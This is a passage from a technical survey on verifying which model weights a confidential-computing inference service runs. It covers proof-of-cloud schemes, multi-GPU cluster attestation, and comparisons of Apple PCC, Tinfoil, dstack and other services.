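If the chip can't be protected from its owner, a verifier can try to find out who physically controls it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) proposes adding evidence that the machine is in a trusted data centre. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach call this Proof of Cloud in *Mind the Gap* and compare two ways of providing it.

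Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is the simpler one. An Intel server generates a Platform Instance Identity (PIID) when its owner installs it. The cloud provider signs a statement that this PIID belongs to its fleet, and the CPU includes the PIID in its quotes. The verifier accepts a quote only if its PIID matches the one in the signed statement. It should therefore reject a quote signed with a key stolen from a server in an operator's office, because no provider has endorsed that server.

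The client now has to trust the provider's inventory and physical security. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest data centre operator could move an endorsed server to a laboratory and keep producing acceptable evidence until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its records. POE also doesn't cover the hypervisor.

The second design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) from *Proof of Cloud* (2025), combines the CPU's evidence with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module that the infrastructure provider vouches for. The CPU and the module record some of the same startup measurements, and the CVM's evidence includes a hash of the module's attestation key. A verifier can therefore detect when a CPU quote from one machine is paired with a module quote from another. The verifier also times the replies, since forwarding a challenge to a distant machine adds delay.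 On dedicated servers, DCEA uses another Intel feature to check the hypervisor.

DCEA requires the client to trust the chip maker, the provider and the module's maker. It also assumes that the CPU's attestation keys remain secret. A forger with a stolen PCK could write the expected measurements and hash into a quote, and the defence would then depend mostly on the module and the timing.

Few services could use these schemes when the Ritual engineer wrote the survey. Intel had published POE but hadn't released the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Microsoft's cloud signed evidence that a CVM was running in Azure. Google's cloud didn't sign equivalent evidence for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines, though work on this was reportedly under way. The engineer notes that anyone can download the firmware for Google's CVMs, run it on their own TDX server and get a quote that looks like one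 from Google.

An alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, uses human witnesses to check that a particular provider controls a particular server. Its specification also describes cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but neither was in use. The witnesses can work with a provider that won't sign endorsements, but they have to check every CPU individually, and the client has to trust the witnesses.

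### Measuring distance with network delays

A verifier can also estimate location without the operator's word. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, c. If a reply arrives after a round trip of t seconds, the machine can't be farther away than

d = ½ × t × ⅔ × c

A round-trip delay of 0.79 milliseconds means that two machines are at most 79 km apart. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured delays to a rented NVIDIA B200 from 169 points around the world. After discarding one point with an impossible result, they placed the GPU within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

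An operator can add delay but can't make signals travel faster, so a short delay shows that something nearby replied, though it might be a relay. Alpay and Alpay therefore also measure tiny timing differences between a GPU's parts and use them as a fingerprint. The fingerprint stayed stable over six hours at full load. The method distinguished two different GPU products, but the tests didn't include two units of the same product.

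This would help an auditor who can run programs on the GPU, but a client who only sends prompts can't take the fingerprint. 44 km is also too coarse to distinguish a guarded hall from a workshop across the road. Even an exact location wouldn't reveal an interposer if the operator owns the hall. The verifier also has to trust the measurement points to report their positions and times correctly.

### Lists, inspections and seals

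Chuang and colleagues suggest that verifiers could accept only CPUs on a list of individual chips known to be in secure places. The verifier then has to trust whoever compiles the list. If a company owns its data centre, an outside inspector should compile the list, because the company would otherwise be vouching for itself.

An inspection shows only what was there on the day. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* describes an arrangement, citing Apple, in which a certifying party checks the site and hardware, and sensors detect any later intrusion. A tamper-evident enclosure could also show inspectors whether anyone had opened a server since their last visit. Either way, the verifier has to trust the people who make, install and check the seals or sensors.

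A sealed server may already have lost its key. The survey explains that a factory reset gives an Intel server a new PIID, which makes endorsements of the old one invalid. Inspectors could use this to establish a clean starting point:

1. They open the server, look for an interposer and seal the enclosure.
2. They watch a factory reset, which creates a new identity.
3. They add the new identity to a signed list.
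4. The verifier rejects quotes from any server that isn't on the list.
5. The inspectors return to check the seals and remove any server that someone has opened.

The procedure works only with all its parts. Without the list, the operator could use a key from an unsealed server, and without the seals it could extract one from an approved server. Nobody has shown how often inspectors would have to visit, but if extraction takes 15 minutes, checking the seals only once a year could leave clients relying on forged evidence for months.

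| Safeguard | What it adds | Whom the verifier newly has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed ownership of CPUs | The quote comes from a known provider's fleet | The provider's records, guards and staff |
| Evidence from a second security chip | The CPU's evidence fits that of a provider's machine | The provider and the maker of the second chip |
| Network timing | Something near the claimed site replied | The measurement points |
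| A list of inspected CPUs | Keys from other servers don't work | The inspectors and whoever signs the list |
| Seals and sensors | Someone can detect later access | Their makers, installers and inspectors |
| A GPU report tied to the CPU | Reports from unrelated GPUs don't work | NVIDIA's firmware, to identify the CPU |

A longer-term alternative is to build chips that are harder to attack. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open designs in which a chip regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Opening the chip to find the key would tend to destroy those variations. According to the survey, these designs are years from production. Clients would still need to check that factories had built the published design.

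### What the evidence is worth from three operators

The evidence is most reliable when an AI company rents its servers from a large cloud provider that gains nothing if the company runs a smaller model than it claims. The company has a motive to cheat, but only the provider has the physical access needed to attach anything to the memory. The survey describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An attack there would need an insider, and several people might notice it. However, KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff could attach an interposer, and that the attack would leave no trace.

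This depends on evidence that the machine is in the cloud. Without a provider's endorsement, the company could rent one cloud server for show and forge quotes from its own office. The cloud must also be independent of the model's developer, which was not the case when Google DeepMind tested Gemini in Google's cloud, because Google both made the model and owned the hardware. If the cloud is independent, the endorsement is current, the firmware is up to date and the measured code is sound, a client has good reason to believe the evidence about h.

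The evidence is much weaker when a company runs the hardware in its own data centre. The equipment needed to forge it costs little compared with running a large model, and there is no outside guard to stop the company. The evidence still catches honest mistakes, such as an engineer deploying the wrong checkpoint, and it makes cheating harder for an employee who has only remote access. A company that wants to swap models secretly must also deliberately forge evidence, which is harder to explain to a court and may require several employees to keep quiet. But a valid quote adds little to the company's word if the client suspects management of deceiving them. Independent inspection can restore much of the quote's value, though the quote is then only as reliable as the inspectors.

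A state can do everything a company can, and it can also pressure the parties that the verifier relies on. The Ritual engineer cites national security letters, which are US demands for records that can forbid the recipient from disclosing the demand. The US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The engineer speculates that Intel and AMD keep root keys for their chips and that a government could demand them. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and a demand for records may not extend to signing keys. But a state that runs its own data centres doesn't need the chip maker's help, because it can use an interposer in private and spend far more than $1,000.

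Evidence from a state's own machines therefore gives a rival state very little assurance by itself. It could help inspectors decide which servers to examine, but most of the assurance would come from their access to the site. For open weights, a verifier could also run the same model in several countries and compare the results. According to the survey, a single honest operator can then expose a false answer, although the comparison has to allow for small differences caused by random sampling and different hardware.

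## Can a cluster of many GPUs and servers be attested as one?

A cluster can be attested as one, but mostly through software. Today's chips sign evidence about single GPUs and single confidential virtual machines (CVMs), so a program has to combine this evidence into one claim about the cluster. NVIDIA supports confidential mode for groups of up to eight GPUs in a server. Support for connections between servers is less developed, and there is little independent evidence about confidential computing across a whole rack.

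Large models need clusters because they don't fit on one GPU. The 70-billion-parameter model in earlier examples takes up 140 GB, but an H100 has 80 GB of memory. At the same precision, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB, about three times the memory of a server with eight H100s. The GPUs also need room for the intermediate results of each user's conversation.

An operator can split a model in two main ways. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each layer. With two GPUs, a layer with weights W and input x becomes

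Wx = W_1 x_1 + W_2 x_2

where each GPU multiplies its half of the weights by its half of the input, and the GPUs then add their results. If one GPU has the wrong weights, the sum is wrong in every layer. In a pipeline, the last machine produces the text, so it could ignore what it receives and answer with a smaller model. A client therefore learns little from evidence about 15 machines out of 16. It needs to know that:

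- every GPU and CVM is genuine and runs approved software
- each one holds the right part of the weights
- nobody can read or change the traffic between them
- no unlisted machine takes part

### Eight GPUs in one server

NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode on Hopper is called Protected PCIe. The host gives one CVM all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitches, the chips that connect the GPUs over NVLink (NVIDIA, 2025). The CVM exchanges encrypted data with the GPUs through staging buffers, as it does with a single GPU, but the GPUs send each other plaintext over NVLink. This protects the data from other customers because none of them has a GPU on the same switches, though someone with physical access could in principle tap the connections. According to NVIDIA, attestation in this mode measures the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs.

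Protected PCIe can't change its encryption keys while the CVM is running. Each encrypted transfer uses a number that must not repeat under the same key, and transfers fail once these numbers run out. The operator then has to restart the CVM, and clients need new evidence.

Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Software support came later, and in August 2025 NVIDIA still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, a limit it called temporary. A user in the thread later reported working systems with eight B200 GPUs, and NVIDIA now lists B200 and B300 servers as supporting up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink.

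The host can also divide a B300 server into partitions for different customers. It does this with Fabric Manager, an NVIDIA program that configures the switches. Fabric Manager offers 15 fixed partitions: one with eight GPUs, two with four, four with two, and eight with one. A customer who needs three GPUs has to take four.

| | Hopper Protected PCIe | Blackwell multi-GPU mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
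| GPUs per CVM | 8 | 1, 2, 4 or 8 |
| Traffic over NVLink | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Who has the switches | One CVM | The host, which can share them among CVMs |
| Evidence about the switches | Covers their configuration | Doesn't cover their routing tables |

NVIDIA's software for confidential containers requires the operator to assign all the GPUs on a host to one virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*. A client that wants only some of a host's GPUs therefore needs different software.

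### Tests on a B300 server

The most detailed public test of these partitions is in *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026). Yin and Wang work for Phala, the confidential computing company behind dstack, and used dstack to launch the CVMs. The server maker Supermicro gave them access to the machines. Yin and Wang have a commercial interest in the technology, but they also published what failed and what they didn't test.

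| Setup | What worked | What they didn't test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One CVM with 2 GPUs | CUDA programs and encrypted NVLink | Operations that combine results from all the GPUs |
| Two CVMs with 2 GPUs each, at the same time | Each CVM saw only its own GPUs | Attacks by a malicious host |
| One CVM with 4 GPUs | All four GPUs reported healthy connections | CUDA programs |
| Two CVMs with 4 GPUs each, at the same time | Both started and passed GPU attestation | CUDA programs |
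| One CVM with 8 GPUs | The GPUs' connections were visible | CUDA programs and copying between GPUs |

In the two-GPU test, one GPU copied data to the other at 510 GB/s inside the CVM, about 45 times as fast as a single program could copy data from the CVM to a GPU. Yin and Wang describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, which is too high for these figures. They didn't measure how much NVLink encryption slows the connection. Their B300 results come from single runs, and they have since returned the hardware.

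The eight-GPU test failed because of a Fabric Manager bug on the host. This leaves an important gap, since an operator would most likely use an eight-GPU partition for a large model. NVIDIA's own benchmark partly fills the gap. The company ran a 397-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights on a B300 server in confidential mode. The weights take up about 397 GB and each GPU has 288 GB of memory, so NVIDIA must have split the model across at least two GPUs.

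### The host still controls the switches

Yin and Wang also found that a customer on a B300 server can't verify Fabric Manager. The host runs this program outside the CVM to set the routing tables, which determine where the switches send NVLink traffic. A client can check the CPU's quote and the GPUs' reports. Software in the CVM can also see which GPUs it has and whether their connections are healthy. But no signed evidence covers the Fabric Manager program, its settings or the routing tables.

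A malicious host could therefore send traffic to the wrong GPU. If only the CVM's GPUs have the encryption keys, the wrong GPU can't read the data, and the model probably just stops working. The danger is greater if Fabric Manager can influence which GPUs receive the keys. Yin and Wang don't explain how the GPUs agree on their keys or demonstrate an attack, so the effect on model identity is uncertain.

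The gap appears to remain open. NVIDIA's B300 benchmark used a newer driver than Yin and Wang did, but NVIDIA still describes the evidence as GPU reports combined with CPU measurements and doesn't mention Fabric Manager. Giving all eight GPUs to one CVM keeps other customers off the switches, but the host still configures those switches. Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and running Fabric Manager in its own CVM so that clients could attest it.

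### From one server to the next

Servers in a cluster usually exchange data through remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving its processor. With GPUDirect RDMA, the card can access GPU memory directly. This conflicts with confidential mode, which keeps outside devices away from that memory, and NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the two as incompatible. Without GPUDirect RDMA, data can travel from one server's GPU to another's like this:

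1. The GPU encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer.
2. The first CVM decrypts it, encrypts it again for the second CVM and sends it over the network.
3. The second CVM decrypts it and encrypts it for its own GPU.
4. The second GPU copies the data in and decrypts it.

This is secure if the CVMs check each other's evidence before they connect, but it can be slow. When Yin and Wang turned off NVLink, their GPUs fell back to an ordinary network protocol and transferred data at only about 10 MB/s. If each machine in a pipeline passes on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token (16,384 bytes), a 10 MB/s connection could carry about 610 tokens per second. This might be enough to generate text for a few users, but an 8,000-token prompt would take 13 seconds to cross each connection. A well-designed network path should be much faster. Tensor parallelism between servers would be harder, because the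 GPUs have to exchange results in every layer.

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) could remove some of these steps. It is an industry standard that lets a CVM accept a device, such as a GPU or network card, into its protected environment. The CVM checks the device's identity and measurements, and the device locks its configuration. If the CVM accepts the configuration, the device can access the CVM's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe connection. TDISP doesn't protect data after it leaves a network card, so traffic between servers needs its own encryption.

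Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper has a section on TDISP, but in May 2026, Yin and Wang wrote that TDISP hadn't yet reached mainstream software. They left both TDISP and RDMA for future work.

### Confidential computing across a rack

NVIDIA also sells racks in which 72 GPUs share one NVLink network. The GPUs could exchange encrypted data directly, which could avoid the slow path between servers.

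It isn't clear whether confidential mode works on the Grace Blackwell racks. Supermicro's marketing page *Secure AI* advertises it for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 NVIDIA Grace CPUs. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* says that the lack of support on the small GB10 chip doesn't apply to all Grace Blackwell chips. But *Supported Platforms* doesn't list the rack among the hardware for confidential containers. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix*, which covers its general AI software, lists the GB300 NVL72 as "bare metal only", meaning without virtual machines. An operator who wants to run CVMs on this rack should ask NVIDIA for written confirmation.

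NVIDIA makes much stronger claims about its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, introduced in January (NVIDIA, 2026). The company calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment and says that one security domain covers its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. According to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026), these processors sit in 18 compute trays, with nine more trays for the NVLink switches. NVIDIA's product page doesn't specify whether a verifier would receive one signed statement for the rack or separate evidence from each of the 108 processors, nor whether the evidence covers the routing tables.

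Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported in November that the racks were already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, but it didn't mention confidential mode. A customer may be able to rent a rack without being able to attest it.

| Technology | Announced or documented | Shipping in late 2026 | Tested by outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
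| Encrypted NVLink in Blackwell servers | Documented for up to 8 GPUs | Yes | Partly, with CUDA programs on 2 GPUs only |
| GPUDirect RDMA in confidential mode | Documented as incompatible in August 2025 | No sign of it | No |
| TDISP for GPUs | Documented in NVIDIA's white paper | Not in mainstream software as of May | No known test |
| Confidential mode on the GB300 NVL72 | Announced by Supermicro | Unclear | No known test |
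| Confidential mode on the Vera Rubin NVL72 | Announced by NVIDIA | Racks yes, confidential mode unclear | No known test |

A service that spreads a model over several Vera Rubin racks would still have to protect the network between them and combine their attestation evidence.

### One digest for sixteen servers

Suppose an operator serves a trillion-parameter model from 16 Blackwell servers. Each server runs one CVM with eight GPUs, so the verifier receives 16 CPU quotes and 128 GPU reports. A server with two CPU chips still needs only one quote, because the quote describes the CVM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) notes that Intel's hardware encrypts the traffic between the two chips.

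The operator splits the 2 TB of weights into 128 shards of about 15.6 GB, one for each GPU. Let s_j be the hash of shard j. Server i hashes its eight shards and combines their digests into

d_i = H(s_(8i−7) ‖ … ‖ s_(8i))

For example, server 1 combines s_1 to s_8, and server 2 combines s_9 to s_16. Each server puts its d_i in the evidence, and the verifier computes a digest for the whole model:

D = H(d_1 ‖ d_2 ‖ … ‖ d_16)

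If any server loads a different shard, or two servers swap places, D changes. The servers can hash their shards in parallel, which is much faster than hashing 2 TB on one machine.

D differs from the auditor's digest h because h is computed from the original files. The auditor can run a public splitting program on those files and publish D alongside h. Splitting the model across a different number of GPUs would change D, so the auditor would have to publish a value for each layout.

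dm-verity avoids this problem. Every server opens the same disk image with root hash R but reads and checks only its own part. All 16 quotes contain the same R, however the operator splits the model. R doesn't show which part each server loads, so the client also has to check the measured settings that specify it.

### Fixing who belongs to the cluster

The digests show which weights the servers loaded, but the client also needs to know that these servers work only with each other. The CVMs could ensure this by agreeing on a list of members:

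1. Each CVM checks its own GPUs and creates a key pair.
2. It gets a quote that covers its public key, its position in the cluster, its d_i and a nonce from the other CVMs.
3. The CVMs check each other's quotes and write a list M with the position, public key and d_i of all 16 members.
4. Each CVM computes C = H(M) and refuses connections from any machine whose key isn't on the list.
5. When a client sends a nonce, each CVM returns a new quote that covers C, the nonce and its own public key.

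If all 16 quotes contain the same C, the client knows the members agree on the list. An operator can't add a seventeenth machine unnoticed, because the others would refuse to connect to it. The member that sends the reply can sign it together with C, or the client's encrypted connection can end inside that member's CVM. The verifier should also confirm that the 128 GPU reports all have different device identity keys. Otherwise, one group of GPUs could supply reports for several servers.

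Checking 144 pieces of evidence is a lot of work for a phone or a browser. One CVM could instead act as a coordinator that checks all the evidence and gives clients a single quote containing C and D. Clients then have to trust that the coordinator's measured code did the other checks correctly. An auditor can still check all the evidence from time to time.

Key release can help, but it doesn't by itself limit the cluster to its intended machines. If the key broker checks each machine separately, it may also approve an extra machine running the same image. To prevent this, the broker would have to keep a list of members and refuse any others.

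### When a server is compromised or replaced

One compromised server can make the claim about the whole cluster false. An attacker who controls the last server in a pipeline can answer with any model, and a compromised server earlier in the pipeline can change the results it passes on. An operator can do this deliberately with only one stolen Intel attestation key, by forging a quote for an ordinary machine and adding that machine to the list as server 16, while the other 15 servers and their 120 GPUs are genuine.

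The risk grows with the number of servers. If each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of the 16 is compromised is

1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 15%

In practice, the risks aren't independent, because the servers usually run the same image on the same type of chip. A bug in the image could expose all of them at once.

An operator that discovers a compromised server should remove its key from the list and stop the service until the remaining members have agreed on a new one. Replies signed under the old C are doubtful from the earliest time the attacker might have had control. If nobody knows when that was, the client can't rely on any of them as evidence of which model answered.

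An ordinary failure is easier to handle. Suppose server 5 breaks down and the operator replaces it. The new server's CVM creates its own key, loads the same eight shards and sends its evidence to the other members. They replace the old key with the new one and compute a new C. D stays the same, so the auditor's findings still apply. A client that detects the new C has to request new evidence before it sends another prompt.

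The members must not accept a replacement under the old C, because otherwise an operator could show a client one set of machines and later use another. They also need to close their connections to the old server, because a machine that seemed to have failed could come back online. The same procedure applies when an operator restarts a CVM to get new encryption keys, since the restarted CVM creates a new key pair. The list may therefore change often in a large cluster, even without an attack.

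## What do commercial confidential inference services attest?

Most commercial services attest the software on their servers, mainly to support a promise that prompts stay private. Tinfoil's evidence also covers a public hash of the weights, which anyone can recompute for an open model. Apple's evidence lets a phone or computer check the server's code, but Apple's public descriptions don't mention the device also receiving a hash of the weights. Google publishes neither source code nor binaries for its Private AI Compute service, so outsiders have less to inspect.

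### Private prompts, wrong model

Prem, a small provider, runs decryption, model routing and inference inside CVMs. Only a gateway that handles encrypted data sits outside them, and Prem promises that prompts never exist in plaintext outside a CVM. That promise would still hold if the model router sent every request to a smaller model than the customer chose.

The industry usually describes the problem as one of secrecy. In NVIDIA's account, model owners fear theft of their weights, infrastructure owners fear malicious workloads, and customers fear that someone will read or misuse their data. The account doesn't include the risk that a customer receives answers from the wrong model.

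*OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open-source inference service for Intel TDX and the H100, compares six earlier designs on seven properties: end-to-end encryption, deletion of user data, reproducible builds, user anonymity, remote attestation, a root of trust outside the operator's control, and hardware that anyone can buy. None of these properties concerns the weights, so a service could have all seven and still run a quantized copy of the model it advertises.

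### Apple Private Cloud Compute

Apple Intelligence sends requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). The original version runs on servers with Apple's own chips. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a request goes through these steps:

1. The device builds a request that contains the prompt, the desired model and some settings.
2. A load balancer, which doesn't know who the user is, suggests a small group of servers.
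3. The device checks each server's certificate and attested measurements. It accepts only software that Apple has entered in a public log.
4. It encrypts the request to the keys of the servers that pass.

The device checks the server before sending anything, and a load balancer can't read the prompt. Apple left remote shells and general-purpose logging out of the servers, which can run only code that Apple has signed.

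Apple's position on weights is less clear. It states that model files have the same integrity protection as code, using the mechanism that protects the system volume on a Mac. This should stop an intruder from altering a model on the server's disk. But Apple decides which model files are valid, and the list of what it commits to publish covers "the measurements of all code" and the matching software images but doesn't include weights.

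Outsiders have had to study Apple's model through its answers. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers reverse-engineered Apple's software and turned off a security feature on a Mac so that they could send their own prompts to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). PCC's scores on the MMLU benchmark were lower than Apple's published figures but comparable to them. The researchers also concluded that the model had stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, although Apple had announced a new one in January. A public weight digest in the attestation evidence would have shown whether the model had changed, without any benchmarks.

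Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple plans for physical attacks. It photographs the components of each server at high resolution, seals the machine and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams check it again while an observer from outside the company watches. The server gets a certificate only after this check. Random routing prevents someone who compromises one server from choosing whose prompts arrive there.

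These measures are useful against thieves and dishonest employees. They are less useful to a user who distrusts Apple's management, because Apple makes the chips, certifies them, writes the software and runs the service. This is the main objection to PCC in *OpenPcc*.

### PCC on Google Cloud

In 2026 Apple extended PCC to machines it doesn't own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers in Google Cloud with Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation. The servers run new Apple models that draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini.

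The new arrangement partly addresses the objection to the old one. Apple bases its software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors where a compromised component could leak user data, so a forger would presumably have to defeat both. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the fleet. An attestation key stolen from another Intel server would be useless if devices reject machines that aren't in the ledger, but the announcement doesn't describe such a check.

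Both protections are meant to keep user data private. Apple doesn't mention a weight digest in the announcement, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved. Google owns the machines and helped develop the models, so it isn't a disinterested party that could vouch for which model is running.

The system is also unfinished. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple would keep using its own servers alongside Google's, that nobody had disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved, and that an updated security guide was due later in the year.

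### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD SEV-SNP processors with TPUs, Google's AI chips. *OpenPcc* gives it full marks for encryption, data deletion, anonymity and attestation, but none for reproducible builds. A user could learn from the evidence that a server runs software with a certain measurement, but couldn't obtain that software to check what it does with a prompt or a model.

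*OpenPcc* is inconsistent about whom users of Google's service have to trust. It criticises Google in the text for controlling both the service and the hardware root of trust, but gives Google full marks in a table for keeping the two separate. Half marks would be more accurate, because AMD vouches for the CPU and Google vouches for the TPU.

Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp is also mainly about privacy. Its attested connection, third-party relay and anonymous credentials protect the user's prompts and identity. They would give the phone no information about which weights the server had loaded, even if the connection resisted every relay attack.

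Microsoft Azure sells both confidential virtual machines (CVMs), which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list alongside similar offerings from Amazon and Google, and ready-made inference, for which they name Azure AI services as an example. A company that rents a CVM can build its own server image and put a hash of the model weights in the boot configuration. If it only calls a ready-made model, it depends on whatever evidence Microsoft provides, and evidence that a CVM is running in Azure doesn't identify the model inside it.

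### Tinfoil, from the published hash to the client's check

Tinfoil serves open models on NVIDIA GPUs with AMD or Intel processors. It says it has not seen another provider offer the same guarantee about weights. This is a vendor's assessment of its competitors, but Tinfoil's documentation is detailed enough to trace the weight hash to the user.

The root hash R of the weight image used to go directly on the kernel's command line. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* now describes one more link. A configuration file contains R, the container images and the version of the operating system image, and the command line contains the SHA-256 hash of that file:

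weights → R → configuration file → its hash on the command line → launch measurement

If Tinfoil changes one weight, every later item in the chain changes too. For an open model, the process works like this:

1. **Publishing the hash.** Tinfoil computes R from a fixed version of the model on Hugging Face and puts the configuration file in a public GitHub repository.
2. **Logging the release.** An automated process on GitHub calculates the measurements that a server with this configuration should have. It signs them with a certificate issued for that process and adds them to Sigstore, a public log that Tinfoil doesn't run.
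3. **Starting the model server.** Software in the CVM compares the configuration file with the hash on the command line, opens the weight image with R and checks the GPUs. If a GPU fails, the server doesn't start.
4. **Approving the model server.** A router, which runs in its own CVM, checks the model server's evidence against the latest logged release for that model. It also records the server's TLS key.
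5. **Checking the router.** Tinfoil's software on the user's computer checks the router's evidence, compares it with the log, and confirms that the router's TLS key matches the one in the evidence. Only then does it send a prompt.

An ordinary user relies on Tinfoil's own software at step 5. Tinfoil (2025) says all verification runs on the client, which is better than trusting a result from Tinfoil's servers. But the user sees only that the check passed, and a faulty or malicious verifier could report success without checking anything. The code is open source, so an expert can read it or write a replacement. Users of a web page built with the JavaScript verifier get the checking code from whoever runs that page, possibly a new copy on each visit.

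The user also relies on the router at step 4. The user's software never examines the model server's evidence, and may not be able to, because Tinfoil restricts connections to those servers. The router's code is public and measured, so relying on it is much better than trusting an ordinary gateway. The router publishes a list of the models it serves, with the release and expected measurement for each. A careful client could read this list over the checked connection, find the release on GitHub, take R from the release's configuration file and recompute R from the original weights. For a model like Kimi K2, that would mean downloading hundreds of gigabytes.

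The rule at step 4 doesn't guarantee a particular set of weights. The router's code fixes which GitHub repository belongs to each model name, but the router accepts the latest release in that repository. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with different weights under the same name without changing the router's measurement, and the user's software would still report success. Anyone who looked could see the new R, but a client that accepts only the audited model has to keep its own copy of R and compare it each time.

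Tinfoil also uses caching proxies that serve stored attestation reports. A stored report can't contain a fresh nonce from each client, so the connection's security depends on the TLS key staying inside the CVM. Clients don't have to trust the proxies, because an altered report would fail the signature check.

Tinfoil promises less privacy than Apple does in one respect. For billing, the router sends Tinfoil the customer's API key, which identifies the account, along with the model used, the time and the token counts. It doesn't send the text of prompts or replies.

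The backend documentation doesn't mention physical attacks. An operator with a key extracted from an Intel server could forge the evidence that the router checks at step 4 or that the user's software checks at step 5. The public log wouldn't reveal the forgery, because the forged measurements would match a genuine release.

### Services on dstack

Phala's dstack lets other companies run containers on confidential hardware, so the company that builds a service partly determines what its customers can check. According to Phala's *Attestation Integration*, the evidence contains a hardware signature, a hash of the code and configuration, and data chosen by the software. It has no separate entry for the weights. The evidence still covers the model if the measured configuration includes a hash of the weights and the server enforces it. If the configuration only tells the server to download a model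 by name, the evidence identifies the server but not the weights.

For some applications, Phala records updates on a public blockchain. To change the configuration, an operator submits the new version and receives a token. The operator then registers the new configuration's hash on the blockchain and completes the update by sending a second request with the token and proof of registration. Outsiders can see on the blockchain that a change took place, but the hash alone doesn't reveal what changed.

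Customers can't always get the evidence themselves. Phala's interface returns quotes and event logs only for machines whose operators have agreed to publish them. Chuang and colleagues have shown that a forger with a stolen Intel key can pass dstack's checks from a machine with no TEE protection.

### Comparison

Google's column in the table is based on *OpenPcc*, and "not graded" means the point is outside the seven properties *OpenPcc* grades. "Unstated" means the provider's own description doesn't address the point.

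| | PCC on Apple's chips | PCC on Google Cloud | Google Private AI Compute | Tinfoil | Services on dstack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Apple's own server chips | Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell, Google Titan | AMD SEV-SNP and Google TPUs | AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, with NVIDIA GPUs | Mainly Intel TDX, with NVIDIA GPUs for AI |
| Weight digest in the evidence? | Code yes, weight digest unstated | Unstated | Not graded | Yes, through the configuration file | Only if the operator includes it |
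| Can outsiders rebuild the software? | No, but they can inspect the binaries | Unstated, but Apple promises to publish the binaries | No | Yes, according to Tinfoil | Depends on the operator's containers |
| Who checks the evidence? | The user's device, with Apple's software | The user's device, with Apple's software | The user can | Tinfoil's software checks the router, which checks the model server | The client, if the operator makes the evidence available |
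| Link to the session or reply | The device encrypts each request to attested keys | Encryption between the device and the TEE | Encryption that ends at the inference server | Attested key for the connection or the message | The software can put a key in the evidence |
| Publication of updates | Public log, with binaries within 90 days | Apple promises to publish all binaries | No source code or binaries | GitHub and the Sigstore log | Blockchain record for some applications |
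| Physical attacks | Inspections, seals and random routing | Hardware ledger and two roots of trust | Not graded | Unstated | Successful forgery in TEE.fail |

None of these descriptions mentions a signature like those in the Trusted Model Environment and KNOX, which tie each reply to a weight digest. The services instead protect the connection, so a user who saves a reply can't later prove to a court or regulator which model wrote it, even if the checks convinced the user at the time.

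### What a public release log can show

Suppose an operator wants to give one journalist a special server image that runs a different model or records prompts. That image has its own measurement. If the journalist's software accepts only measurements from a public log, the operator has to add the image's measurement to the log, where everyone can see it. The operator can't remove the entry without detection.

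The log arranges its entries in a hash tree, so a client needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that a measurement is among a million entries. A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. Neither proof stops the log's operator from keeping two logs and showing one only to the journalist. Clients or independent monitors have to compare the root hashes they receive to detect this.

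A log makes a secret or targeted release detectable, but only if someone inspects what was logged. The operator could add such a release openly and describe it as a routine update. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish its binaries, or until a newer version is available if that comes sooner. Users may therefore send prompts to software that no outsider has examined.

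Examining the software is also hard. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log, download each release and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac. But Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple publishes only part of the source code, that outsiders can't rebuild the binaries, and that the binaries lack the symbols that would help researchers understand them.

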